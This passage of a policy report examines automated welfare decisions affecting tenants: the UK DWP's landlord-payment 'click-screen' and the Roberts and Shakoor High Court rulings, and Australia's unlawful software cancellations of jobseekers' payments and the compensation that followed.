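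The DWP itself runs a much larger review programme for Universal Credit. It set up Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to find mistakes in existing claims, and the government has extended them to 2031, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). The DWP says it has reviewed more than a million cases and stopped over £1 billion in incorrect payments. The charity Child Poverty Action Group reports in *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* that the department expected to find mistakes in around 30 per cent of the claims it reviewed. At that rate, about 700,000 of the first million reviews would have found no mistakes.

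Better selection could spare many of those people a review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions. The department's older model covers only advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The new one would select from claims already in payment, and many of those claimants rely on the money for rent. A good test result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the housing benefit model also did well in its pilot.

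A month earlier Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were justified, and how the results differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Lilian Greenwood replied for the government that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

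That is compatible with the test, because a model can choose a claim for review and a member of staff can then refer it to the fraud team. But the reply gave none of the figures Spencer had asked for, so it did not show how often the department's models are right or whom they select. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Commons spending watchdog, had already told Civil Service World that departments need to be open about machine learning if they want the public to trust it. For tenants, the most useful figures would be how many claims the department suspends because someone did not reply to a review, and how many of those it later reinstates.

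## Rent paid to landlords from Universal Credit before the tenant was asked

Most tenants on Universal Credit receive the money for their rent in a single monthly payment with the rest of their benefit, and then pay the landlord themselves. Until December 2025, a council or housing association could have the rent paid directly to it by making an online request. The DWP usually agreed without contacting the tenant, who found out from a message in their online account.

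Paying the landlord directly without first asking the tenant is less drastic than what happened to Maya, because the rent still gets paid. But a tenant who disputed the debt, or was about to move out, could object only after the department had decided. Two tenants who objected had to go to the High Court.

### Two ways of paying the landlord

A "managed payment" sends the housing part of Universal Credit straight to the landlord. DWP's *Alternative Payment Arrangements (APAs)*, the guidance in force in 2024, has two lists of circumstances that may justify one. Tier 1, where the need is "highly likely or probable", includes addiction, homelessness, domestic abuse and rent arrears of two months or more. Tier 2, where the need is less likely, includes past arrears and having just left prison or hospital.

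These lists are only a guide. The legal test is in a regulation that a deputy High Court judge, Burns (2026), quotes in *Shakoor v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*. A managed payment must appear "necessary to protect the interests of" the claimant, their partner, a child they are responsible for or a severely disabled person they care for, and the landlord's interests do not count.

An arrears deduction repays old rent debt out of the standard allowance, the part of Universal Credit meant for living costs, so it leaves the tenant less for food and heating. In 2024 a landlord could ask for one if the tenant owed at least two months' rent on their current home. The maximum was 20 per cent of the allowance until 30 April 2025, when the department cut it to 15 per cent, according to govdiff's *Universal Credit and rented housing* (2025), a record of changes to government web pages.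 A landlord can request a managed payment at the same time, which covers rent that the tenant would have to pay anyway. The two arrangements often run side by side, as Shelter's *Direct payment of housing costs to landlords* explains.

### Granted "without further investigation"

In 2017 DWP made it easier for social landlords to request payments from tenants' Universal Credit. The aim was to protect vulnerable tenants and landlords' finances from a wave of evictions caused by the introduction of Universal Credit, according to *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful*, a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer. Social landlords apply through the Landlord Portal, a website that private landlords cannot use. DWP's staff guidance, *Money guidance and Alternative Payment Arrangements*, described landlords with access to the portal as "trusted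 partners" who could request a managed payment whenever they saw a need and have it granted "without further investigation".

Officials handled requests using a "click-screen", a program that displayed what the outcome should be after they entered certain information. A landlord's statement that the tenant owed two months' rent was enough for the request to be granted. So a person took part in every decision, as Maria's caseworker did, but had heard only from the landlord.

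Private tenants had slightly more protection. According to Inside Housing's *DWP’s direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit ‘unlawful’, High Court rules*, since 2017 they had been able to challenge a managed payment within seven days of the landlord's request if they had no arrears or were withholding rent in a formal dispute over repairs. Neither group had any say before an arrears deduction began. Tenants could not appeal to the tribunal against a managed payment after it was made, but they could ask the department to reconsider, which took about 50 days or more.

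It is unclear how many people this affected. The newspaper report refers to tens of thousands of requests from landlords a year. Garden Court North's *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* (2025), by the chambers of the barrister who brought the first of the two cases, suggests "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of deductions. The two figures may measure different things, since one request can lead to a deduction every month.

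### Nathan Roberts and the £504

Nathan Roberts, a law graduate, rented from the Guinness Partnership, a housing association. At the start of 2024 his Universal Credit came to £1,218.44 a month, including £459.64 for housing and £390.06 for his disabilities. In March he learned from a message in his online account that Guinness would receive the whole housing amount and a further sum towards arrears, which turned out to be £44.74. This reduced his next payment by £504.38, to £714.06.

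Roberts replied that he owed Guinness nothing. They were in dispute over repairs and had already agreed a date for him to move out. A managed payment is supposed to protect the tenant's home, but Roberts was leaving his. An official would have found this out by sending him one message before approving the request.

He wrote to the department repeatedly and twice threatened legal action, but for months had no success. Officials took three months to reject his formal challenge, then reversed their decision a few days later when they learned that he was taking them to court. According to his solicitors' account, Bindmans' *The High Court finds another DWP benefits deduction scheme is unlawful* (2025), the department refunded him only after he had lodged his claim, and admitted that it had made the payments in error.

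For most people the matter would have ended there, and the next tenant whose landlord used the portal would have gone through the same process. But Roberts continued his case against the policy, and Mr Justice Fordham ruled in his favour on 16 January 2025.

### A computer program treated as a policy

Roberts had to show that there was a policy to challenge. The guidance on trusted partners came close to saying that staff need not contact the tenant, but no document said so outright. The department could have argued that its officials were free to call the tenant.

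Fordham found that, in practice, officials entered the information the program required and followed the outcome on the screen. An official could in theory have ignored the program and rung the tenant, but this was very unlikely. The judge concluded that the department had a policy of telling staff that they did not need to hear from claimants before paying landlords. Garden Court North describes the program as "in effect a highly directive policy".

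This makes it easier to challenge automated systems whose rules exist only in code. It also means claimants' lawyers may have to ask how a program works, which they would not normally do in a case about benefits policy, because the instruction that decided their client's case may not appear in any published document.

The department had trouble describing the program. Before the claim began, it gave Roberts no information about the process. Its first defence left out something significant, which Fordham called "particularly chilling" because the department was using that defence to argue that the case should not get a full hearing. It apologised and gave a second account in its evidence, then a third shortly before the hearing because parts of the second were wrong. During the two-day hearing the judge received two different answers on one point, and the department gave a fourth account afterwards.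 Since the department's lawyers needed four attempts to explain the program, a tenant with 50 days to wait and no lawyer had little hope of finding out why the money had gone.

### Why the policy was unfair

Fordham accepted that managed payments can prevent eviction and homelessness, but he objected that the department had left out the person it was trying to protect. Tenants might know that they had already paid the rent or did not owe it, that there was no real risk of eviction, or that they were about to leave. The official heard instead from a landlord, whose interests might be different. He wrote that the power to make these payments was "not a handy rent-collection mechanism". A review could not make up for leaving the tenant out, because a tenant who won would still have spent months on a reduced benefit.

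The department had reason to expect the ruling. In 2022 the High Court decided in *Timson* that officials needed to hear from claimants before taking money from older benefits to pay third parties such as utility companies, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2023. *Deductions from benefits*, a guide from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), argues that the same principle should apply to Universal Credit because the legislation is similar.

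Fordham suggested that withholding rent may be a tenant's only leverage in a dispute over repairs, and that the department could be undermining it without knowing. This worried housing lawyers. In Nearly Legal's *No deductions without prior warning* (2025), the solicitor Giles Peaker responds that lawyers universally advise tenants against withholding rent. The landlord can still bring an eviction case for the arrears, and a counterclaim over repairs may not cancel the debt. Tenants also seldom set the withheld rent aside. A managed payment might prevent some of them from making a serious mistake, but an official can't tell which ones without asking about the dispute.

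### Debbie Shakoor's 105 days

Debbie Shakoor cared for her father, who was a tenant of Wokingham council, west of London. In April 2022 the council reported that she was just over £6,000 behind with the rent and at risk of eviction. The department agreed to a managed payment and deductions, which she did not dispute. When her father died, she had no right to take over his tenancy, because he had spent part of the previous year in a care home and they had not lived together for the required 12 months. The council evicted her in November 2023 and housed her in temporary accommodation.

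On 6 May 2024 she told the department that she had moved into a one-bedroom council bungalow. By the next day it had set up a new managed payment. The table shows what followed, with dates from the judgment by Burns.

| Date | What happened | Days since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | The department tells Shakoor it will pay her rent to the council; she objects the same day | 0 |
| 15 May | The arrangement takes effect | 8 |
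| 20 May | The department confirms that it will not issue a formal decision | 13 |
| 24 July | She threatens legal action | 78 |
| 19 August | She issues her claim, and the department asks for evidence | 104 |
| 20 August | The department decides to continue the arrangement | 105 |
| 24 March 2026 | The High Court declares the original decision unlawful | 686 |

Shakoor had objected eight days before the arrangement took effect, so the department had time to look at her case first. She rang on the day of the decision and again three days later. The second member of staff she spoke to could find no correspondence about arrears and guessed that the council had wanted "to cut out the middleman". A case manager was supposed to ring her back but never did.

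The department said the council had asked for the payment because of severe debts and a history of arrears. Shakoor doubted that the council had made any request, and neither side could produce one in court. She pointed out that she had only just become the bungalow's tenant and could not owe rent on it. The council had a court judgment against her for about £7,000 from earlier litigation, but she disputed that debt and believed the council owed her a similar sum.

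The eventual review was brief. On 19 August the department asked for rent statements and evidence that she was "no longer" having multiple debt problems. She replied that afternoon by asking who had said she had such problems. At 8.14 the next morning, a case manager wrote that the arrangement would continue because she was not willing to provide evidence. Two days later, the department admitted in a letter that it should have reviewed the arrangement when she first objected.

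### What the court decided

Shakoor represented herself and won, but she did not get the order she had asked for. The department conceded that the May decision was unlawful because it had neither given reasons nor asked for her views. Burns also found the decision irrational, since officials had followed an almost automatic process and never considered whether the payment was necessary to protect her.

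The department argued that none of this still mattered because it had looked at the case again in August. Burns rejected this argument. The August decision dealt with debts and arrears but, like the first, did not address whether the tenant needed protection. There was also evidence that staff had marked her messages about the disputed debt "No reply needed". A human had looked at her case after she complained, but had asked her to disprove the landlord's reasons.

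She wanted the court to order the department to issue a formal decision with reasons. Burns refused, because she already knew the reasons from the August letter and the department would find it difficult to produce new ones for a decision it had made almost two years earlier. She had not asked him to cancel the managed payment, so it was still in place at the time of the judgment, although he suggested that the department might now choose to review it.

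A lawful review might have reached the same result. Shakoor had recently left temporary accommodation, which is a Tier 2 factor, and had a history of arrears. But staff are supposed to consider whether people with such a history can now manage their own money, and Burns accepted that Shakoor could. Nobody at the department had applied the legal test, so it is impossible to tell whether she should have kept control of her rent.

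### The new rules and the paused payment

During the Roberts case, the department introduced a temporary process for social tenants. The managed payment still started at once, but the tenant had seven days to challenge it and 14 more to send evidence. The tenant could challenge it only on the grounds that the rent was up to date or that there was a dispute over repairs. Fordham considered these grounds too narrow.

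Since the permanent change on 3 December 2025, tenants have usually had 14 days to object to a managed payment and provide evidence before it begins, according to DWP's guide for landlords, *Universal Credit and rented housing*. An official must then decide whether to approve the payment, even if a trusted partner requested it. Roberts and Shakoor had no such check before managed payments began.

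Arrears deductions took longer to change. Fordham's ruling covered them too, but the department did not announce that tenants could object to them until 10 June 2026, nearly 17 months later, according to the update log in DWP's *Universal Credit and landlords* (2016). Deductions come out of the money people live on, so there was a good case for changing them first.

A serious drawback of the new process is that the department stops the tenant's Universal Credit payments while it waits for the tenant's answer and decides. The guide makes no exception for living costs. It advises landlords to apply shortly after the tenant's payday so that the department can decide before the next payment is due.

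A tenant might be paid Universal Credit on the 20th of each month. If her landlord applies on 22 October, she has until 5 November to object, and the department then has 15 days to decide before her next payment. If he applies on 12 November, she has until 26 November. If she needs all that time to find her rent statements, her payment will be at least six days late. The delay could be longer because the guide sets no deadline for the official's decision. She has little control over when the landlord applies, and a private landlord may not even know when she is paid.

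For someone in Roberts's position, this could be worse in the short run than the old system. He lost £504 but received the other £714 on time. Under the new rules, a badly timed request could delay the full £1,218, even if the official rejected it. He would get the money much sooner than he got his refund, but he would have nothing from Universal Credit for food in the meantime.

In *UC Payments being frozen*, an undated thread on an online forum for benefits advisers, a former member of a Universal Credit housing team says that an open request blocks the payment but that case managers can pay the claimant manually. If they still can, they could pay the living costs on time and hold back only the amount the landlord wants. It would be better still if the system did this automatically, because a tenant who has just missed a payment may not know that she can ask for a manual one.

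### Whether landlords can afford to wait

The best argument for paying landlords quickly is that arrears can cost people their homes. Most housing association tenants can still be evicted under ground 8 if they owe two months' rent. A managed payment stops the debt from growing as long as it covers the rent, and a deduction then reduces it. If a tenant owes exactly two months' rent, a first deduction of £44.74 that reaches the landlord before the hearing would bring the debt below the threshold, and the landlord could not use ground 8.

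Landlords also worry about losing income. A commentator quoted by LandlordZONE warned that without quick deductions, or a good alternative, more landlords might refuse tenants on Universal Credit. That would hurt people looking for a home, though this warning is a prediction and not evidence of what landlords have done.

Many tenants may also prefer the arrangement. A commenter on Nearly Legal's article, writing from a council landlord's point of view, reported that most of the tenants they asked were very happy with direct payment. Claimants in Scotland can choose it. But if most tenants would agree, asking them should seldom lead to a dispute, and a tenant who is happy with the request could say so on the first day.

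A fortnight is also short compared with the time the payment takes. The first managed payment normally reaches a social landlord six to eight weeks after deductions start, because the department pays these landlords on a separate four-week cycle. To protect tenancies by paying faster, the department could save more time by shortening that delay than by not asking the tenant. An extra two weeks could still matter to a housing association tenant with a court date, since in Maria's case the hearing came only about ten weeks after the notice. But the landlord who has asked for a managed payment also decides whether to go to court, and can wait until the money arrives.

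There is little evidence on how many evictions direct payment prevents. Housing Benefit has a stricter rule: the council must pay the landlord once the tenant owes eight weeks' rent. In UK Parliament's *Housing Benefit* (2026), a minister, Sir Stephen Timms, said in November that the rule is meant to protect the tenancy before the landlord can seek possession. He also said the department had made no specific assessment of how well the current arrangements work and holds no data on Housing Benefit claimants' rent balances.

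Evidence on the new Universal Credit process is also thin. For now there are only signs of the problems advisers are dealing with, and not the more useful figures on how many tenants object, how many succeed and how long the department withholds their payments. CPAG publishes template letters for people who want to challenge the department in court, and one from 2026 argues that a managed payment was an unlawful use of the power. Another, *JR110 template PAP MPTL and rent arrears deduction to wrong landlord* (2026), is for tenants who have told the department they moved house, but it keeps paying their former landlord. The 14 days to object come before a managed payment starts, so they don't help these tenants, who can fall into arrears at the new address while the department pays for the old one.

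## Australia's automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments

Between April 2022 and July 2024, Australian government software unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers. Before each cancellation, an official considered the jobseeker's latest failure to meet a requirement and decided there was no reasonable excuse for it. Officials normally spoke to the jobseeker as part of this check, which nobody at the DWP did for Nathan Roberts. The check failed because officials made only one of the two judgments the law required.

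Australia's earlier automated scheme, Robodebt, relied on averaged income figures and billed many people for money they did not owe. Its Royal Commission concluded in July 2023 that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". By then, the unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments had been going on for 15 months.

### From the first demerit to cancellation

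Australians on unemployment benefits must complete tasks known as mutual obligations, such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for failing to complete them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Most jobseekers have an employment services provider, which the government pays to help them find work. The provider sets their tasks and records any they fail to complete.

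The table shows what happens to someone who keeps missing appointments without a good reason. It is based on a flowchart in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

| Failure | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | A demerit, and a move from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone | Provider |
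| 2nd | Another demerit | Provider |
| 3rd | Another demerit, and an interview about whether the person can manage the tasks | Provider |
| 4th | Another demerit | Provider |
| 5th | Another demerit, and a formal assessment; a person found capable of the tasks enters the Penalty Zone | Provider, then Services Australia |
| 6th | Loss of one week's payment | Services Australia |
| 7th | Loss of two weeks' payment | Services Australia |
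| 8th | Cancellation; the person must reapply and gets nothing for four weeks | Services Australia |

A jobseeker leaves the Warning Zone after six months without a failure and the Penalty Zone after three. Missing a job interview can take a person straight to the next interview or assessment. After a cancellation, the jobseeker returns to the start of the Penalty Zone. Some people lost their payments more than once; DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* reports 985 cancellations among the 964 people.

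In 2025 the JobSeeker Payment for someone with a partner was A$715.10 a fortnight, so a cancellation cost them at least two payments, or A$1,430. The Ombudsman cites research with a poverty line of A$978 a fortnight for a single adult. Few people on these payments probably had a month's rent saved.

Jobseekers can also have their payments suspended until they "reconnect", for example by attending a new appointment, after which they receive back pay. In the Green and Warning Zones they have five business days to respond before a suspension starts, but in the Penalty Zone it starts immediately.

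### "Must" becomes "may"

Until April 2022, the law said that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An official at Services Australia therefore only had to decide whether the jobseeker had such an excuse. If the official recorded no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the Penalty Zone, the software immediately cancelled the payment. This was a sensible way to automate the old law because a human had nothing else to decide.

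On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may", so the official had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when a jobseeker had no excuse. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Another example might be a jobseeker with a poor excuse who was a week from eviction.

Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse. The official's guidance did not mention the second question. In the Roberts case, the DWP's click-screen at least showed officials an outcome they could in theory reject. In Australia, an official who thought cancellation was too harsh would apparently have had to record an excuse they did not believe.

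Officials did examine jobseekers' excuses. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second of the two reports, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures by people in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. It rejected 27 per cent of them after talking to the jobseeker. Given so many disagreements over excuses, officials would probably also have spared some people cancellation if anyone had asked them to consider it.

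### How two agencies missed the change

DEWR had drafted the amendment and did not expect it to change how anyone worked. It told the Ombudsman that the aim was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". Its policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. The lawyers later said that the amendments were never designed to support automated decisions.

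Services Australia nearly spotted the problem. In April 2021, about a month before the bill went to Parliament, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was intended to support existing processes, not to change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. The bill was large and both agencies were working quickly, which partly explains why the question went unanswered.

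Later checks were unlikely to find the fault either. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and in its quality checks, Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support. Both agencies believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so those decisions passed. An alarm set to halt the system when cancellations rose would probably not have helped, since the software was working as it had before the law changed.

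The software also had faults unrelated to the amendment. Two errors kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and DEWR's attempt to fix them created a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties. A fourth put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could manage their tasks. That error had existed since the framework began in 2018, but DEWR found it only in May 2024. According to the Ombudsman, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and could give no assurance about the integrity of the decisions it produced.

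### Ten months from warning to pause

The fault came to light by accident, when outside lawyers noticed it while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | "Must" becomes "may" |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers warn DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice on the problem |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations for persistent failures, without announcing it |
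| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's secretary gives a Senate committee the figure of 964 people |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting those people |
| August 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes a report on the unlawful cancellations |
| December 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes a report on compensation and providers |

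DEWR therefore knew for almost ten months that its cancellations might be unlawful before it stopped them. It took nearly six weeks to request formal advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused cancellations as soon as it heard the warning, but found that it had enough information to act once the draft advice arrived in March. By continuing the cancellations, the department left jobseekers to bear the risk that its decisions were unlawful.

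Pausing the cancellations would have cost little. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. DEWR later paid an average of about A$1,445 in compensation. At that rate, stopping in September 2023 would have cost roughly half a million dollars in benefits, compared with the A$1.26 billion or so that the department spent on its main employment programme in 2024–25. This estimate excludes any effect on how many people kept their appointments, but DEWR could have restarted cancellations quickly if the advice had been favourable.

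Despite the pause, the software cancelled the payments of another 45 people after 4 July, under the separate rule on failing to reconnect within four weeks. The total for persistent failures remains 964. Some coverage mistakenly gives it as 9,642, which runs 964 together with a footnote number in the Ombudsman's report.

DEWR was slow to tell anyone. The welfare charity federation ACOSS learned about the legal advice at a briefing on 27 November 2024, according to its letter to the minister, *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024). In February 2025, seven months after cancellations for that reason had stopped, Services Australia was still sending letters warning jobseekers that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

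### The providers' part in the penalties

All 964 people had a provider when they lost their payments. Providers had issued the demerits that moved these people toward the Penalty Zone, and Services Australia does not review demerits. Anyone who disputes a demerit has to raise it with the provider or complain to DEWR.

Officials who examined providers' decisions often disagreed with them. Between July 2022 and July 2024, DEWR's desk reviews removed 17 per cent of the recorded failures that had put someone in the Penalty Zone. When Services Australia rejected a failure by someone already in that zone, the most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, at 21 per cent each. In 7 per cent of the rejected cases, there had been no failure. Some of those jobseekers had attended on time, and others had never received proper notice.

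Services Australia also assessed 3,820 jobseekers between July and September 2024 and found that 51 per cent could not meet the requirements in their plans. The agency objected when a draft of the Ombudsman's report described these findings as overturning providers' decisions. Its objection has some force, because in 60 per cent of these cases the main reason was information that the jobseeker had only just disclosed, so the provider could not have taken it into account.

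But providers are supposed to ask about such problems and record them. The Ombudsman found that the background notes they passed on were often minimal and generic. In the cases the investigators examined, the outcome depended most on whether jobseekers could speak up for themselves and were willing to discuss their personal lives with an official they had never met. The investigators watched only a handful of interviews, so this finding is tentative, but it is consistent with the high share of decisions that depended on new information.

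Providers faced few consequences for poor decisions. Over two years, DEWR issued 11 warning notices and put one provider on a performance improvement plan. It also sent 29 providers a total of 85 requests to explain inappropriate use of the framework, all between May and July 2024. Where DEWR lacked the data to judge part of a provider's performance, its rules set the rating at "moderate", meaning the provider is meeting expectations. In 2023–24 alone, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 jobseekers.

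Suspensions in the Penalty Zone take effect before an official at Services Australia looks into the failure. Officials rejected 27 per cent of the failures, or about 4,900, which is roughly five times the number of unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman took this rate as a sign that many suspensions were inappropriate, called the immediate loss of payment unfair, and recommended giving people five days to respond before their payment stops. Back pay limits the damage if the person reconnects quickly, but it may arrive after the rent is due.

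In its formal response, Services Australia did not accept this recommendation because suspension policy is a matter for DEWR. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department", which committed DEWR to reviewing immediate suspensions but not necessarily to ending them.

### Compensation for the 964

DEWR reviewed its records for all 985 cancellations. It recommended compensation for 603 people without asking them for anything, and invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 did, and 37 of them qualified. The department found another 11 by checking its files again, which brought the total to 651. By 1 December 2025 it had paid 604 people A$872,963.80.

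This suggests that considering the second question would have changed many decisions. According to the Ombudsman, the department compensated only people who would have kept their payments if an official had applied the law properly. On that basis, about two-thirds of the 964 should have kept theirs. DEWR, however, describes a looser test for its first round, when it repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the records. Some of those people might have lost their payments even after a proper decision.

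It is harder to draw conclusions about the 307 people who did not reply. More than two-thirds of those who replied were successful, but people with strong cases may have been more likely to reply. Some who did not reply may have moved, or been unable to work out why they had missed an appointment three years earlier. The department's first letter did not help them, because it did not say when or why their payments had been cancelled.

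The Ombudsman concluded that the process was not fair or reasonable. People who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim, and the letter confirming compensation did not say how much they would get. By December 2025, nobody had made one of these claims. The Ombudsman would have preferred the department to ask everyone about all their losses before deciding what to pay. That could have delayed money for the 603 people whose cases were clear from the files. The department could have avoided this delay by paying them first and then sending a simple form for other losses.

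For most of these people, the interval was much longer than the four-week bar. Someone whose payment stopped in April 2022 waited more than three years for the first letter, and even the last people to lose their payments waited about 11 months.

### Evidence on homelessness

Neither Ombudsman report says how many of the 964 people lost their homes. Of the 964, 24 per cent had at least one official "vulnerability indicator" on their record. These indicators include homelessness, mental illness, drug or alcohol dependency and caring responsibilities, but the Ombudsman gives no separate figure for each. An indicator also describes someone's situation as officials knew it, so it would not show whether the cancellation caused a later eviction.

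Between July 2022 and July 2024, homelessness was the reason for 5 per cent of Services Australia's decisions to reject a Penalty Zone failure and spare the person a penalty, probably around 200 cases. The human check worked in these cases because the official heard about the person's housing and accepted it as an excuse. It is unclear how many other homeless people did not mention their housing or could not persuade the official.

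Before the 2022 amendment, a jobseeker's housing situation counted only if it explained the missed appointment. A tenant who overslept and was behind with the rent had no valid excuse, even if she would lose her flat after a month without benefits. The amendment allowed officials to consider that risk, but the software prevented them from doing so.

First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those who lost their payments unlawfully, but on average only 16 per cent of people using provider-based employment services. The figures do not show how much of this difference was due to providers' decisions, remoteness, language or other causes.

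### Human decision-makers and the Digital Protections Framework

In December 2025, the government announced funding, without specifying the amount, for human decision-makers to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for mutual obligation failures. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) says these decision-makers will have to take account of the risk of homelessness, family violence and other barriers. To weigh the risk of homelessness, an official would need to know whether the jobseeker rents and how far behind on rent they are, and providers' notes may not contain that information.

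Since 2022, the same Act that changed "must" to "may" had also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on the use of technology in employment services. It had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023 but put it off after the Robodebt Royal Commission, which had examined the harm done by automation. The department wanted the framework to be consistent with planned government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have made the framework and revised it later.

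DEWR consulted the public on a draft framework in September 2026 and is still considering the responses, according to its progress page. The draft covers technology in decisions and services across all the federal government's employment programmes. How much it would have helped the 964 jobseekers depends on its final wording and on whether anyone checks that the software follows the law. For more than three years, the secretary broke the 2022 Act's requirement to make the framework, and jobseekers had no practical way to enforce it.

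### The penalties that returned in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted two parts of the compliance system. It can again suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work, and cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect within four weeks of being told to. The cancellation rule is a default stop, and it affects far more people than the rule applied to the 964. Before the pause, it ended more than 80,000 payments in a single year, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint statement by five advocacy organisations (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026).

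This rule had its own software fault. The system counted the four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of from the notice telling the person to reconnect, which shortened the deadline by about two days. Economic Justice Australia, which represents welfare law centres, estimates that around 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. Many of them may have lost nothing, because they had found work and stopped claiming, or would have missed the correct deadline too. The error harmed people who would have reconnected in the last two days.

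The department justifies the restart mainly by its legal duties. In August, its secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that DEWR is responsible for running its systems within the law as Parliament made it, and called the restart an important step towards that. He also said the wider work helps connect people with jobs and keeps employment services fair. He made the restart conditional on software changes, successful testing and better guidance for decision-makers.

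The promised human decision-makers are for the penalties that remain paused, including cancellation for persistent failures. Duggan expects these penalties to return in the first quarter of 2027, with human involvement "where required by law". The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says the cancellations that have already resumed can happen without human oversight. DEWR's guidance for decision-makers suggests that staff may have some role, but the department has not promised that a person will consider the risk of homelessness before each of these cancellations.

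The five organisations want the government to abolish the whole framework, including suspensions. They sit on the department's advisory group and say the department has not answered their questions about whether suspensions are lawful. Automated systems and providers kept suspending payments throughout the reviews. The Antipoverty Centre had earlier reported a 23 per cent rise in suspension notices from providers in one quarter. The organisations also say callers to DEWR's helpline routinely wait more than three hours for help with unfair penalties, a serious delay for someone with a four-week deadline. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) also reports warnings that people could be left without money for food or rent.

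Abolishing suspensions would remove a quick way to get jobseekers' attention, and the government regards penalties as part of helping them into work. The Ombudsman's proposal of five days' notice would keep the penalty but give jobseekers in the Penalty Zone a chance to explain before their payments stop. People in the other zones already have that chance. The proposal would not satisfy critics who think no one should lose subsistence income over a missed appointment.

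In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation for other wrongful cancellations. *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers cancellations for refusing work, leaving or losing a job through one's own conduct, and missing the four-week deadline to reconnect. The last type goes back to December 2020. DEWR uses its records to choose whom to invite by email, and under its *Principles of compensation*, it will invite people when it is unsure whether they qualify. People who are not invited can also apply.

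Under the scheme, a written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit, and other financial losses of up to A$250 need little proof. Larger claims need documents, such as rent statements or a letter from an estate agent, which a tenant evicted in 2021 may no longer have. The scheme also excludes stress and anxiety unless they are part of a personal injury, although the Ombudsman had recommended that the department consider such losses for the 964.

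DEWR compensated 603 people from its own files, but everyone in the new scheme has to apply. The department aims to decide within 90 days but says this will not always be possible. With so many potential claims, it would struggle to examine every old cancellation by hand. But when it asked people for more information last time, only 15 per cent replied, and people who lost their homes may be among the hardest to reach by email.

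Meanwhile, the four-week deadline applies again. A jobseeker who received a notice to reconnect on 26 October 2026 and did not respond could lose their payment from about 23 November, at least a month before the new human decision-makers are due to start work on the other penalties.

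## Payments stopped because paperwork went unprocessed in New Zealand and New York, 2026

Australia's four-week deadline is a default stop, which ends a payment automatically once a date passes. It is aimed at jobseekers who do not respond. In 2026, a default stop in New Zealand also cut off thousands of people who had responded, because staff had not finished processing their forms. In New York, tenants lost their rent subsidies because of a backlog of unscanned paperwork.

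### How a backlog looks like a claimant's silence

Suppose two tenants both have a review date of 28 July. One throws the form away. The other hands hers in on the 20th, but it joins a backlog of several thousand unprocessed forms. On the 28th, the software checks each tenant's record for a completed review, finds none, and stops both payments. Nothing in the records shows that the second tenant met the deadline until someone processes her form.

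Stopping payments by default saves staff from having to chase everyone who fails to reply, but it also means the agency faces little consequence for its own delays. If the agency had to keep paying while it was behind, it would have more reason to catch up.

### New Zealand's yearly reviews

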